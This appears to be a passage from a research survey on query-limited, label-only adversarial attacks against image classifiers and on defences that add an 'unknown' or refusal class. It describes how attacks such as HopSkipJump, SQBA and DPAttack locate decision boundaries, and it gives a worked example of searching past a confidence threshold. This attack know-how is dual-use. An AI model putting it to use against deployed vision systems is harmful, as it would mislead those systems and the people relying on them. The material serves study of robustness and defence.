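The number of queries an attack needs also depends on its starting image. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from many starting photographs and found "hard cases", in which an attack could not get the l2 distortion below 0.9 with 50,000 queries. In one hard case, the attacker wanted the model to label a car "dog", and even 100,000 queries did not help the attacks that estimate gradients. A starting photograph that worked well for the Boundary Attack could work badly for HopSkipJump. Comparisons between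 attacks are therefore more reliable when they all start from the same image, though the choice of image can still favour one of them.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which finds a better starting direction without using any queries. DPAttack divides the original image into small blocks and measures how much each frequency, from smooth shading to fine detail, varies between blocks. It then generates random noise with the same variation and keeps only the sign of each pixel's change as the starting direction. On one ImageNet network, the label changed at an average radius of 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction. To meet a limit of 0.05, DPAttack therefore has to reduce the radius much less than ADBA does.

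The idea is that models are most sensitive to the frequencies in which ordinary images vary most. The evidence is uneven. In a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. In a standard ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness. In an adversarially trained network, it was negative for colour. The starting direction still worked well on ResNet-50.

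DPAttack then compares pairs of patterns at trial radii, much as ADBA does, so its queries must also fall on both sides of the boundary. Unlike ADBA, it reverses runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign instead of blocks of equal size. This reduces a photograph's roughly 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

The next table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05, from tests by Liu and colleagues on 200 ImageNet photographs.

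| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A version of DPAttack with a fixed block size succeeded on 20.5% of images with only five queries, although Liu and colleagues had picked the block size that did best in their tests. DPAttack's advantage is much smaller against adversarially trained networks. On one such ImageNet network, with 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images, ADBA on 45.0% and RayS on 44.5%.

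HopSkipJump's figures in the table probably don't show what it can do. Its success rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 queries, so something other than the query budget must have limited it. Chen and Gu note that its l-infinity version extends an attack designed for l2 distortion. In l2 tests by Maho and colleagues, its success rate tripled between 500 and 2,000 queries.

Liu and colleagues also calculated that an unstructured search on CIFAR-10, which tries random patterns of ups and downs, would need about 15 trillion queries for an even chance of finding a pattern with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient. They then proved that, after any number of queries, their grouping on average matches the gradient's signs at least as well as equal blocks do. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs come in coherent patches and that the starting direction already agrees with them slightly more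 often than chance.

### Borrowing knowledge from another model

DPAttack's head start comes from general knowledge about images. A substitute model, or surrogate, can provide far more specific knowledge. The argument about informative queries doesn't apply to a pure transfer attack, because the attacker finishes searching before submitting the image and isn't trying to learn anything from the target. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in some settings when the attacker uses several surrogates at once. They also describe a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples made with several other models, which stopped nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition.

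Transfer fails when the surrogate's gradient points to a place where the target still gives the right label, and without further queries the attacker can't correct the error. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin combine transfer with queries to the target in an attack called SQBA. It takes its first step along the surrogate's gradient, then uses a binary search to return to the target's boundary. Next it computes several more gradients on the surrogate and queries the target to find which leads closest to the original while keeping the wrong label. When the surrogate's gradients stop helping, the attack switches to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, with about a tenth as many random changes.

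Park and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per network and limited the l2 distortion to 10% of the image's l2 length. The table gives success rates for SQBA with the better of two surrogates, and for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which use no surrogate. Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, was the strongest competitor at these budgets.

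| Target network | Queries | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 | 1.2% | 8.5% | 38.4% |
| | 250 | 9.7% | 10.5% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 100 | 3.9% | 26.8% | 72.0% |
| | 250 | 23.4% | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100 | 2.2% | 11.4% | 65.5% |
| | 250 | 10.2% | 13.6% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-b3 | 100 | 1.7% | 5.5% | 33.8% |
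| | 250 | 5.2% | 7.5% | 38.2% |

The choice of surrogate made a moderate difference. Against ResNet-18, SQBA's success rate with 100 queries fell from 38.4% to 28.1% when GoogLeNet replaced MobileNet-V2 as the surrogate. How an attack used the surrogate mattered more. An older attack that also had GoogLeNet's gradients, but started from random noise, succeeded on only 3.0% of the same images.

A surrogate is useful only to the extent that its boundary resembles the target's. SQBA lost most of its advantage when the target was adversarially trained and the surrogate was not. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 22.5% of images against one such target and 31.9% against another, compared with 22.1% and 27.6% for HopSkipJump.

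A surrogate can replace many boundary queries, but SQBA still needs some. Park and colleagues write that the image must stay close to the target's boundary throughout the search to keep the final distortion small. A defence that hides the boundary would therefore hinder SQBA's refinement stage but do little against a transferred image that already gets a confident wrong label.

### Lower bounds on the number of queries

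Tests can show only how many queries the known attacks need, but Głuch and Urbanke proved a lower bound on the number of queries that holds for any attack by someone who doesn't know the training data. The bound assumes two classes that do not overlap, and its size depends heavily on the type of classifier.

In their nearest-neighbour example, the minimum grows with the number of training examples. The two classes lie on parallel lines, and the classifier draws a jagged boundary between them. A linear classifier trained on the same data draws a straight boundary, which two binary searches are enough to find, however many training examples there were.

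Another of their theorems links the bound to accuracy. Let δ be the model's ordinary error rate and η its error rate under the strongest possible attack. Suppose that no input within the attacker's reach has more than a C × δ chance of being misclassified, where the chance is taken over the training sets the developer might have drawn. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With a 1% ordinary error rate, a 50% error rate under attack and C = 1, the minimum is about four queries, so the guarantee is meaningful only for extremely accurate models.

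The query budgets in the tests also can't be compared directly with the bound. The bound covers all the queries an attacker makes before choosing a single rule to use on every image, while HopSkipJump and the other attacks make new queries for each image.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, count queries as a function of the number of images under attack, which is closer to practice. Their attacker must be perfect, meaning it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. They show that if such an attacker needs few queries, developers need relatively few training examples to learn a robust classifier. So where robust learning requires very many examples, no perfect attacker can succeed with few queries. HopSkipJump is not perfect, since it can get stuck far from the closest adversarial example, so this result doesn't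 establish a minimum number of queries for it.

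## The case for an unknown class

An ordinary classifier has to name a class for every input, so "cat" and "dog" share a border, and a small change near it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a band of "unknown" separates the two classes, the same change produces only a refusal, and an attacker has to push the picture across the whole band to get a wrong answer. If the band is wide enough, the distortion needed exceeds the attacker's limit or becomes obvious to a person.

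Designers can build the "unknown" band by setting a confidence threshold, training the model on examples of what to refuse, refusing when several networks disagree, or refusing within a set distance of the boundary. Most tested their designs only with white-box attacks or with adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model. The main exception is barrier zones, a defence that *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested against HopSkipJump and RayS. On CIFAR-10, the best version with fixed answers had a robust accuracy of 39%, and a version that also randomized its answers reached 87%.

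### How much farther the attacker has to go

Adding a confidence threshold to a trained model can increase the distance from an image to the nearest one the model mislabels, but cannot reduce it. The threshold only replaces low-confidence labels with "unknown", so it removes some wrong labels and adds none.

The extra distance depends on the threshold and on how quickly the model's confidence changes. Suppose there are only two classes, and let p be the probability of "cat", so that its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the simplest classifiers, the log-odds fall at a constant rate as the picture moves straight towards "dog". A picture with p = 0.999 starts at 6.9, and the boundary is at 0. With a threshold of 0.99, the model doesn't answer "dog" until the log-odds reach −4.6, which adds 67% to the distance the attacker has to go. With a threshold of 0.70, the model answers "dog" at −0.85, which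 adds only 12%.

Neural networks are less regular than this. If a network's confidence swings from "cat" to "dog" over a tiny distance, the band is narrow at any reasonable threshold. Training the network to refuse can widen the band.

A band might also slow the search. In the middle of a band, the model answers "unknown" to every tiny random change HopSkipJump tries, so the attack has no direction to follow. The attacker would have to find the far edge of the band, where "unknown" becomes "dog", and work there instead. The case for an unknown class is strongest when that edge lies beyond the distortion limit, because then no search can succeed, however many queries it uses.

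Refusals also give people a chance to step in. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out that after a refusal a doctor can order more tests and a driver can take over from a self-driving car, whereas a wrong answer may cause an accident. They count a refusal as a failed attack because it signals suspicious activity, and later designers have done the same. This makes sense where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, although refusing honest users also does some harm.

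### Training a null class

Hosseini and colleagues doubted that a confidence threshold would be enough, because adversarial examples can make a network confidently wrong. Their method, NULL labelling, adds an extra class and trains the network to give that class a higher probability the larger the change to the image.

They first train the network for one pass over the clean images. Then they attack it on a separate set of images, changing one pixel at a time until the network makes a mistake, and record how many pixels each attack changed. The null probability for a change of a given size is the share of these attacks that succeeded with a smaller change. For example, if 60% of the attacks succeeded after changing fewer than 5% of the pixels, an image with 5% of its pixels changed gets a null probability of 0.6.

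The rest of the training alternates at random between clean images and attacked ones. On a clean image, the network learns to give the right class a probability q. On an attacked image with null probability p, it learns to give "null" the probability p and the right class q(1 − p), and the other classes share what remains. Hosseini and colleagues used q = 0.9 for handwritten digits. With p = 0.6, the target is 0.6 for "null", 0.36 for the right digit and 0.04 divided among the other nine.

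The graded target is meant to protect honest users. New images always differ a little from the training images, so a network that learned to refuse every changed image would also refuse many ordinary ones.

The tests used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker had 150 labelled digits or 250 labelled signs to build a substitute model, and in some tests could also query the target for more labels. Transferred targeted attacks on an ordinary digit network succeeded 66% of the time, even without queries, when the change was 10% of the largest possible. No transferred attack on the digits succeeded against NULL labelling in any setting. On the traffic signs, the success rate was near zero when the attacker changed only a few pixels, and below 10% when the attacker could change any number of pixels by a limited amount each.

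Clean accuracy changed very little, rising from 99.35% to 99.46% on the digits and falling from 97.77% to 97.37% on the signs. However, the band on the traffic signs had gaps. The network usually gave slightly changed signs their original label and heavily changed ones the null label, but it sometimes gave moderately changed signs the label of a different sign.

Hosseini and colleagues found some evidence that refusals deprive an attacker of information. Their attacker used the target's labels to train a substitute model. When the attacker queried the target with adversarial examples, most of the answers were "null", and the substitute learned little about the target's boundaries. They did not test a decision-based attack, which would use the labels to follow the boundary from one query to the next, and their paper came out before the Boundary Attack.

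An attacker can also adapt to the null label when training a substitute. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes an attacker who discards every image that the target labels "null" and trains the substitute on the rest. The attack succeeds only if the target gives a wrong label other than "null". Hosseini and colleagues also tried discarding these images, but found it slightly more effective to keep them and teach the substitute a null class.

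NULL labelling learns what to refuse from attacks, so it might miss attacks that the designer didn't anticipate. In *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020), Roos instead trained a null class on digit-like images made without attacks: noise, averages of several digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. The reasoning is that an ordinary network must divide the whole space of possible images among its classes, including the vast regions where no real image lies, and this leaves boundaries very close to some real images. With a null class, the network can confine each digit to a smaller region.

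The resulting networks classified clean digits nearly as well as ordinary networks and were good at detecting changed ones. But the test was easy, because Roos used only MNIST and only transferred examples made with FGSM, a white-box method that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. An attack that adjusts its next image after each "unknown" answer might find undetected examples that a single step misses.

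### Refusing when networks disagree

BUZz, short for "buffer zones", combines up to eight networks and names a class only if all of them agree. In *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) trained each network on images altered by its own secret transformation. For CIFAR-10, the transformation adds a fixed random pattern to about a third of the pixels and enlarges the image to a different size for each network. The attacker can submit only one changed image, but each network receives a different version of the change. To succeed, the attack has to make all the networks give the same wrong label.

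The attacker in the main tests had all the training data and unlimited queries. It used the defence's answers to label synthetic images, trained a substitute model on them, and attacked the substitute with six white-box methods. On CIFAR-10, most of these methods could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 (the l-infinity limit), or about 13 steps out of 255. The other test used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

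The next table gives the success rate of the best untargeted attack on images that the defence had classified correctly. Clean accuracy counts a refusal as an error.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Fashion-MNIST clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 72% | 94% | 90% |
| Threshold 0.70 | 90% | 48% | 92% | 83% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 85% | 23% | 90% | 70% |
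| Threshold 0.99 | 79% | 11% | 85% | 50% |
| BUZz, 2 networks | 85% | 32% | 85% | 33% |
| BUZz, 4 networks | 81% | 14% | 83% | 20% |
| BUZz, 8 networks | 76% | 7% | 77% | 11% |

The headline figures of 7% and 11% come from the eight-network version, which lost 17 percentage points of clean accuracy on both collections. These are the designers' own results.

Mahmood and colleagues combine the two effects by multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the attack's success rate. This gives the share of all images that the defence classifies correctly when clean and that the attacker fails to turn into a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the share was 26% without a defence, 70% for a single network with a threshold of 0.99, and 71% for eight networks, so using eight networks added almost nothing there. On Fashion-MNIST, a single network with the same threshold reached only about 42%, compared with 69% for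 eight networks.

Adding networks also brought diminishing returns. Against a single network with a secret transformation, the best transferred attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 56% of the time. If the networks failed independently, the rate would be at most 31% for two networks, 10% for four and 1% for eight. The measured rates were 32%, 14% and 7%, so an image that fools several of the networks is more likely to fool the rest.

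The secret transformations seem to matter less than the rule that all networks must agree. Mahmood and colleagues tested a pair of networks with different architectures and no transformations. The best attack succeeded on 37% of images against this pair, compared with 32% against the two-network version of BUZz. Both defences had the same clean accuracy.

BUZz offered little overall benefit against targeted attacks. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded on only 19% of CIFAR-10 images, because a transferred example rarely produces the particular wrong label the attacker wants. BUZz with eight networks cut the rate to 3%, but the loss of clean accuracy cancelled out the gain.

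Mahmood and colleagues did not test decision-based attacks in the 2019 paper because they considered them weaker than transfer attacks and thought they required more queries. They changed their minds in the 2021 paper, after testing them.

### Refusing near the boundary

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) start from an adversarially trained classifier and refuse to classify any image within a set distance γ of its boundary, which lets them prove how much protection this band gives. The other designs relate only indirectly to distance.

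Let an image's margin be its distance from the boundary, counted as positive if the original classifier labels the image correctly and negative if it doesn't. Let F(m) be the share of images with a margin below m, and let ε be the attacker's distortion limit. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that

natural error = F(γ), and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ).

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier refuses or gets wrong. Adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker can change, within the limit, so that the classifier names a wrong class.

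The proof relies on the fact that a change of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε. The classifier outputs a wrong class only if the margin is below −γ, so a change of size ε can't cause this error in an image whose margin starts at ε − γ or more.

If the refusal margin γ is half of the attacker's limit ε, every clean image that the classifier accepts and labels correctly is safe. Suppose the limit is 8 steps out of 255 and the classifier refuses within 4 steps of the boundary. An accepted image starts more than 4 steps from the boundary, and the attacker has to move it more than 4 steps past the boundary on the other side, so the total change exceeds the limit of 8. This protection also holds against label-only attackers, because the accepted wrong answers are out of reach however the attacker searches for them.

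The guarantee requires measuring the distance to the decision boundary exactly, which is generally infeasible for a neural network. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore run a white-box attack on every submitted image and refuse the image if the attack can change its label within γ. If the attack fails to find a nearby boundary, the classifier answers when it should have refused, and the guarantee no longer holds for that image. Running an attack for every query also makes the classifier slow.

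Their second method, CARL, trains one network both to classify and to abstain. During training, an attack searches for a small change to the image that makes the network choose a wrong class. One version of the training penalty is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_y is the probability of the right class and p_a the probability of abstaining. This penalty is close to zero when the network gives nearly all of its probability to those two answers, in any proportion. A separate penalty for mistakes on clean images discourages the network from abstaining on everything, and a weight sets the balance between the two penalties.

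The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The CARL rows use another version of the penalty, with three different weights.

| Method | Clean images labelled correctly | Refused | Labelled wrongly | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Refuse within 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Refuse within 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
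| CARL, weight 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, weight 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, weight 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

With a band of 4/255, the adversarial error is still 29.2%, even though the theorem protects every image that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. Apart from any cases where the distance check failed, these errors come from images that the classifier already refused or mislabelled when they were clean. An attacker can push a refused image out of the band on the wrong side.

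On CIFAR-10, CARL with a weight of 1/2 labelled 1.5 percentage points more of the clean images correctly than the 4/255 band did, and its adversarial error was one point lower. This advantage looks small, but CARL's test was harder. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked it with six methods and counted an image as an error if any of them succeeded, while they used only one method against the distance-based version. On MNIST, CARL more than halved the adversarial error at the same natural error. It also needs no attack at query time and made far fewer outright mistakes on clean images.

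All of these attacks were white-box, so the attacker knew the gradient. This makes them a harder test than label-only attacks in one respect, but they cannot fully replace label-only attacks, because some defences hide the gradient without moving the boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi found that some of their attacks failed for this reason during development, and they changed the network and the attacks to reduce the problem.

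### Teaching the network to lose confidence

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, changes what a network learns from adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the original label as the target. Stutz and colleagues mix that label with a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The uniform share grows with the change to the image, and at the distortion limit the target is entirely uniform. An ordinary confidence threshold then rejects the attacked images, so the method needs neither an extra class nor a second network.

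The hope is that confidence will also stay low for larger changes and other kinds of change. An adversarially trained network learns to give the right label up to the limit, but the training doesn't constrain its output farther out. A network that has learned to become less certain along an adversarial direction might continue that pattern, which would extend the band beyond the attacks used in training. Stutz and colleagues tested this mainly with attacks that seek high confidence in a wrong class. An attacker who sees only labels can't seek high confidence directly, so these results provide little evidence about a search that follows the edge of the rejected region.

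In 2020, Balcan, Blum, Sharma and Zhang gave a theoretical argument for abstention in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. Their attacker changes an image's features, the numbers that a network computes from the image before choosing a class, rather than its pixels. It can move the features any distance, but only within a small set of randomly chosen directions. This setup is meant to represent networks in which a tiny change to the pixels can cause a huge change to the features.

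Balcan and colleagues prove that any classifier that can't abstain will lose to this attacker, however well the data separate into classes. In the simplest case, with two classes and a flat boundary, a random direction points towards the boundary half the time, and an attacker who can go any distance in that direction will eventually cross it. Trying several directions makes success more likely.

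Abstention changes this if the classifier names a class only when the features are close to those of a training example. Each class then occupies a collection of small balls, and everything else is "unknown". When the space has many dimensions, a random line from one ball is very unlikely to hit a ball of another class. Balcan and colleagues prove that such a classifier performs well if the classes are far enough apart and the space has enough dimensions.

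The result shows that abstention can be necessary, but only against an attacker with unlimited distance and random directions. A label-only attacker has a distortion limit and can use earlier answers to choose directions. The proof also concerns refusing inputs far from all the training data, whereas the HopSkipJump paper suggests refusing inputs with low confidence. An image halfway between "cat" and "dog" may meet both criteria, but a confidently mislabelled image may meet only the criterion of being far from the training data.

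### A separate verifier

Recent work has moved towards training a rejection rule against attackers who know about it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept an ordinary classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. When the classifier outputs "dog", the system refuses to answer if the verifier's probability for "dog" is too low. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system refuses about 5% of clean images.

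The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack searches for images that make the classifier give a chosen wrong label and stop the verifier from giving the correct one. It also pushes the classifier's internal activity to resemble its activity on genuine images of the wrong class. The verifier then learns to give these images their original label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that training on attacks against the verifier accounted for most of the gain in detection, while imitating the internal activity mainly improved accuracy on clean images.

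They tested the system on CIFAR-10, on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. In every attack, the attacker knew both networks and the rejection rule. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that fooled the classifier and then got past the verifier, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
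| APGD, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| C&W-style, l2 limit 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the verifier was not trained on it. The nearly identical rates for the two methods suggest that the verifier had not merely learned to recognize PGD. It also did substantially better than rules based on the classifier's confidence or internal activity when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked those rules directly. Even so, more than half of the l-infinity attacks got past the verifier.

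The C&W-style attack got past the verifier almost every time on the two datasets of small images, partly because its limit was looser. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 distortion of about 1.74, while the l2 attack could go up to 3.0. STL-10 images have more pixel values, so the same limit allows less change to each on average, which may explain why the verifier did better there. The verifier had also trained only on l-infinity attacks, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that its protection doesn't carry over reliably to other kinds of change.

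They did not test a label-only attacker. Such an attacker would know less than the one they tested, so the rates above might overstate the danger from label-only attacks. But HopSkipJump and several other attacks of this kind minimize l2 distortion, which is where the verifier did worst.

### Barrier zones against label-only attacks

Barrier zones are the later form of BUZz and keep its secret transformations and its requirement that all networks agree. Mahmood and colleagues added a randomized version, which picks two or six of the eight networks for each query and refuses unless those networks agree. They tested all versions against transferred examples, HopSkipJump and RayS. RayS had 10,000 queries per image, and the l-infinity limits were 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

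The next table gives the share of correctly classified images that survived the best attack of each kind, calculated from Mahmood and colleagues' published scores. An image counts as surviving if the defence answers "unknown". In the column for transferred examples, the attackers also queried the defence to train their substitute model.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, transferred | CIFAR-10, label-only | Fashion-MNIST clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, label-only |
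|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 26% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.99 | 79% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 2 networks | 85% | 75% | 0% | 85% | 10% |
| 4 networks | 81% | 88% | 16% | 82% | 53% |
| 8 networks | 76% | 93% | 39% | 78% | 89% |
| Random 2 of 8 | 85% | 68% | 76% | 86% | 90% |
| Random 6 of 8 | 78% | 90% | 87% | 79% | 92% |

The threshold rows come closest to directly testing the HopSkipJump paper's suggestion. A threshold of 0.99 stopped 89% of transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 but no label-only attacks. Thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 also stopped no label-only attacks. Mahmood and colleagues included thresholds because they considered it a common misconception that refusing low-confidence inputs is enough to stop black-box attacks.

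Requiring several networks to agree worked better, but on CIFAR-10 even eight networks protected only 39% of the images. Picking six of the eight at random raised that to 87%. Mahmood and colleagues explain that the same image can then get different answers on different queries, which makes an attack's gradient estimates less accurate.

A defence without an unknown class helps separate the effects of randomness and refusal. It resizes and shifts each image at random before a single network classifies it. About 85% of its correctly classified CIFAR-10 images survived the label-only attacks, but only 26% survived the transferred examples. On CIFAR-10, then, randomness provided most of the protection against label-only attacks, while refusals provided most of it against transferred examples.

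The results for Fashion-MNIST are more favourable to the unknown class. Eight networks with fixed answers protected 89% of the images from label-only attacks, and randomness added at most three percentage points. The secret transformations there also mixed the pixels within each row, which had damaged clean accuracy too much on CIFAR-10. These stronger transformations may have produced a wider band. But such a result didn't require an unknown class. An adversarially trained network that always named a class protected 96% of its correctly classified images, with a clean accuracy of 81%.

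## The case that an unknown class only moves the boundary

A confidence threshold puts a band of "unknown" between "cat" and "dog", but the "dog" region still has an edge. An attacker who counts "unknown" as a failed attempt can search for that edge in the same way as for the old boundary. According to this objection, the defence forces the attacker to change the image more, but the same search method still works. The defence's value then depends on how far the edge has moved compared with the attacker's distortion limit.

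### The new boundary

Suppose the model answers "unknown" whenever its confidence is below a threshold τ, and the original image is labelled "cat". An untargeted attacker wants any other named class and can record each answer as

φ_τ(x) = +1 if the model names a class other than "cat", and −1 if it answers "cat" or "unknown".

If τ is above one half, only one class at a time can reach it. Apart from exact ties, φ_τ is then the sign of

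S_τ(x) = (the highest probability among the classes other than "cat") − τ.

For a targeted attack, S_τ is the target class's probability minus τ. Either way, the new boundary is the surface where a wrong class has a probability of exactly τ.

HopSkipJump's gradient estimate uses only the +1 and −1 answers. Chen and colleagues' theorem about this estimate assumes a point on the boundary and a gradient that changes at a limited rate nearby. It doesn't require S to compare two classes, so it also applies to S_τ wherever the model's probabilities are smooth. The old boundary can have a corner where "cat" ties with two wrong classes. The new boundary has no corners of this kind, because one class has more than half the probability everywhere on it and no other class can tie with it.

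The estimate need not fail at high confidence, even though probabilities there barely change as the image changes. The attacker sees only the sign of S_τ, which always matches the sign of the log-odds of the leading wrong class minus ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The theorem also applies to this second function, and log-odds need not level off as the probability approaches one.

HopSkipJump always keeps an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original, so it reaches the "unknown" band from the far side. At the edge, its random changes produce a mixture of "dog" and "unknown" instead of the mixture of "dog" and "cat" they would produce without the "unknown" class. The attack never has to escape from the middle of the band, where every answer is the same.

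Refusals also expose information about the model's confidence that labels normally don't reveal. An attacker can infer from "unknown" that the confidence is below τ, and from a named class that it is at least τ.

Other designs have a boundary too, because any rule that always gives the same image the same answer divides images into those that get a wrong class and those that don't. With a trained null class, the boundary lies where a wrong class ties with the null class. If several networks must agree, it surrounds the images that they all give the same wrong label. That boundary can have corners where the individual networks' boundaries cross, although HopSkipJump's success against a random forest suggests that corners alone won't stop the attack.

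### A worked example

Suppose a two-class logistic model has weights with a norm of 10. The log-odds of the wrong class change at a constant rate, so moving the image a distance of 1 in the steepest direction changes them by 10. The original image has log-odds of −5, which means the model gives the right class a probability of 99.3%.

Without a threshold, the boundary is at log-odds of 0, at a distance of 5/10 = 0.50. With τ = 0.9, the wrong class needs log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The attacker has to raise the log-odds by 7.2 instead of 5, so the distance grows by 44%, to 0.72.

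Suppose the attacker already has an image at distance 1.00, directly across the boundary, that the model confidently misclassifies. The binary search back towards the original goes as follows.

| Distance from original | Probability of wrong class | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 50.0% | Unknown |
| 0.750 | 92.4% | Wrong class |
| 0.625 | 77.7% | Unknown |
| 0.688 | 86.7% | Unknown |
| 0.719 | 89.9% | Unknown |
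| 0.734 | 91.2% | Wrong class |

After six queries, the attacker knows the edge is between 0.719 and 0.734. Six queries would have located the old boundary just as precisely. The gradient estimate works equally well at the new edge, because the log-odds have the same gradient everywhere, so curvature causes no error. The threshold increases the distortion of the adversarial example but does not lengthen the search.

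A higher threshold adds more distance. At τ = 0.99 the edge is 0.96 away, an increase of 92%. But above τ = 0.993 this model also rejects the original image, so a threshold that still accepts the original can at most double the distance. A real network's log-odds may rise more slowly or more quickly beyond the old boundary, so the gain for a particular image may be larger or smaller.

### What the threshold gains

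The extra distance is a real gain. In the example, the threshold would stop every attack if the attacker's limit were 0.60, however many queries the attacker used, but it would stop none if the limit were 0.80.

Label-only attacks on ordinary networks often need much less distortion than tests allow. On one CIFAR-10 network, the median l-infinity distortion of Chen and colleagues' untargeted attack was 0.023 after 1,000 queries, 0.008 after 5,000 and 0.005 after 20,000. The barrier-zone tests allowed 0.05, more than six times the median after 5,000 queries. Most such attacks would stay well within that limit even if they needed twice the distortion.

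This helps explain why, in Mahmood and colleagues' direct test on CIFAR-10, label-only attacks beat an ordinary network on every image, with or without a confidence threshold of up to 0.99. They counted "unknown" as a failure for the attacker, so the attacks must have reached confident wrong answers. They also measured survival at only one distortion limit, so their results don't show how much distance the threshold added. The two papers used different networks, so the comparison of distortions is only approximate.

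A threshold can also make an attack harder to start. HopSkipJump's untargeted version starts by adding random noise, and if the model gives noisy images low confidence, it may label them all "unknown". The attack then never gets its first wrong label. A null class trained on noise could have the same effect.

The attacker can get around this by starting from a real photograph of another class, as HopSkipJump's targeted version does. A useful model has to name a class for most unmodified photographs, so many of them can serve as starting points. With a threshold of 0.99, Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classified 79% of clean test images correctly. An attacker trying random photographs of other classes would therefore need fewer than 1.3 attempts on average to find one that the network accepts. A binary search between that photograph and the original must then find an edge of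 the region where the attack succeeds, because the photograph is inside that region and the original is outside it.

However, a photograph may be a worse starting point than noise because the search can get stuck far from the best adversarial example. A threshold could make this more common by dividing the region of accepted wrong answers into separate parts. Attacks such as RayS, which change every pixel by the same amount, can't start from a photograph directly. They need a pattern of pixel increases and decreases that produces a confident wrong answer for some size of change.

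Finally, in a targeted attack, the attacker may be able to make the chosen class the most probable one within the distortion limit but never raise its probability to τ. The threshold then stops the attack, and a better search can't help. How often this happens depends on how easily an attacker can make the model confidently wrong.

### High-confidence adversarial examples

The least distorted adversarial example has low confidence because it lies on the boundary. An attacker who can add more distortion can move the example past the boundary until the model assigns high confidence to the wrong class. The PGD attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network got past a confidence threshold almost every time, which shows that this can be easy with access to the gradient.

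The C&W attack has a setting for this purpose. It can require the network's raw score for the target class to exceed every other score by a margin κ. The network turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. With ten classes, the target's probability is therefore at least

1 / (1 + 9 exp(−κ)).

A margin of 4.4 guarantees a probability of 0.9, and a margin of 6.8 guarantees 0.99. For a threshold τ, the required margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − τ), so each extra nine in τ adds about 2.3.

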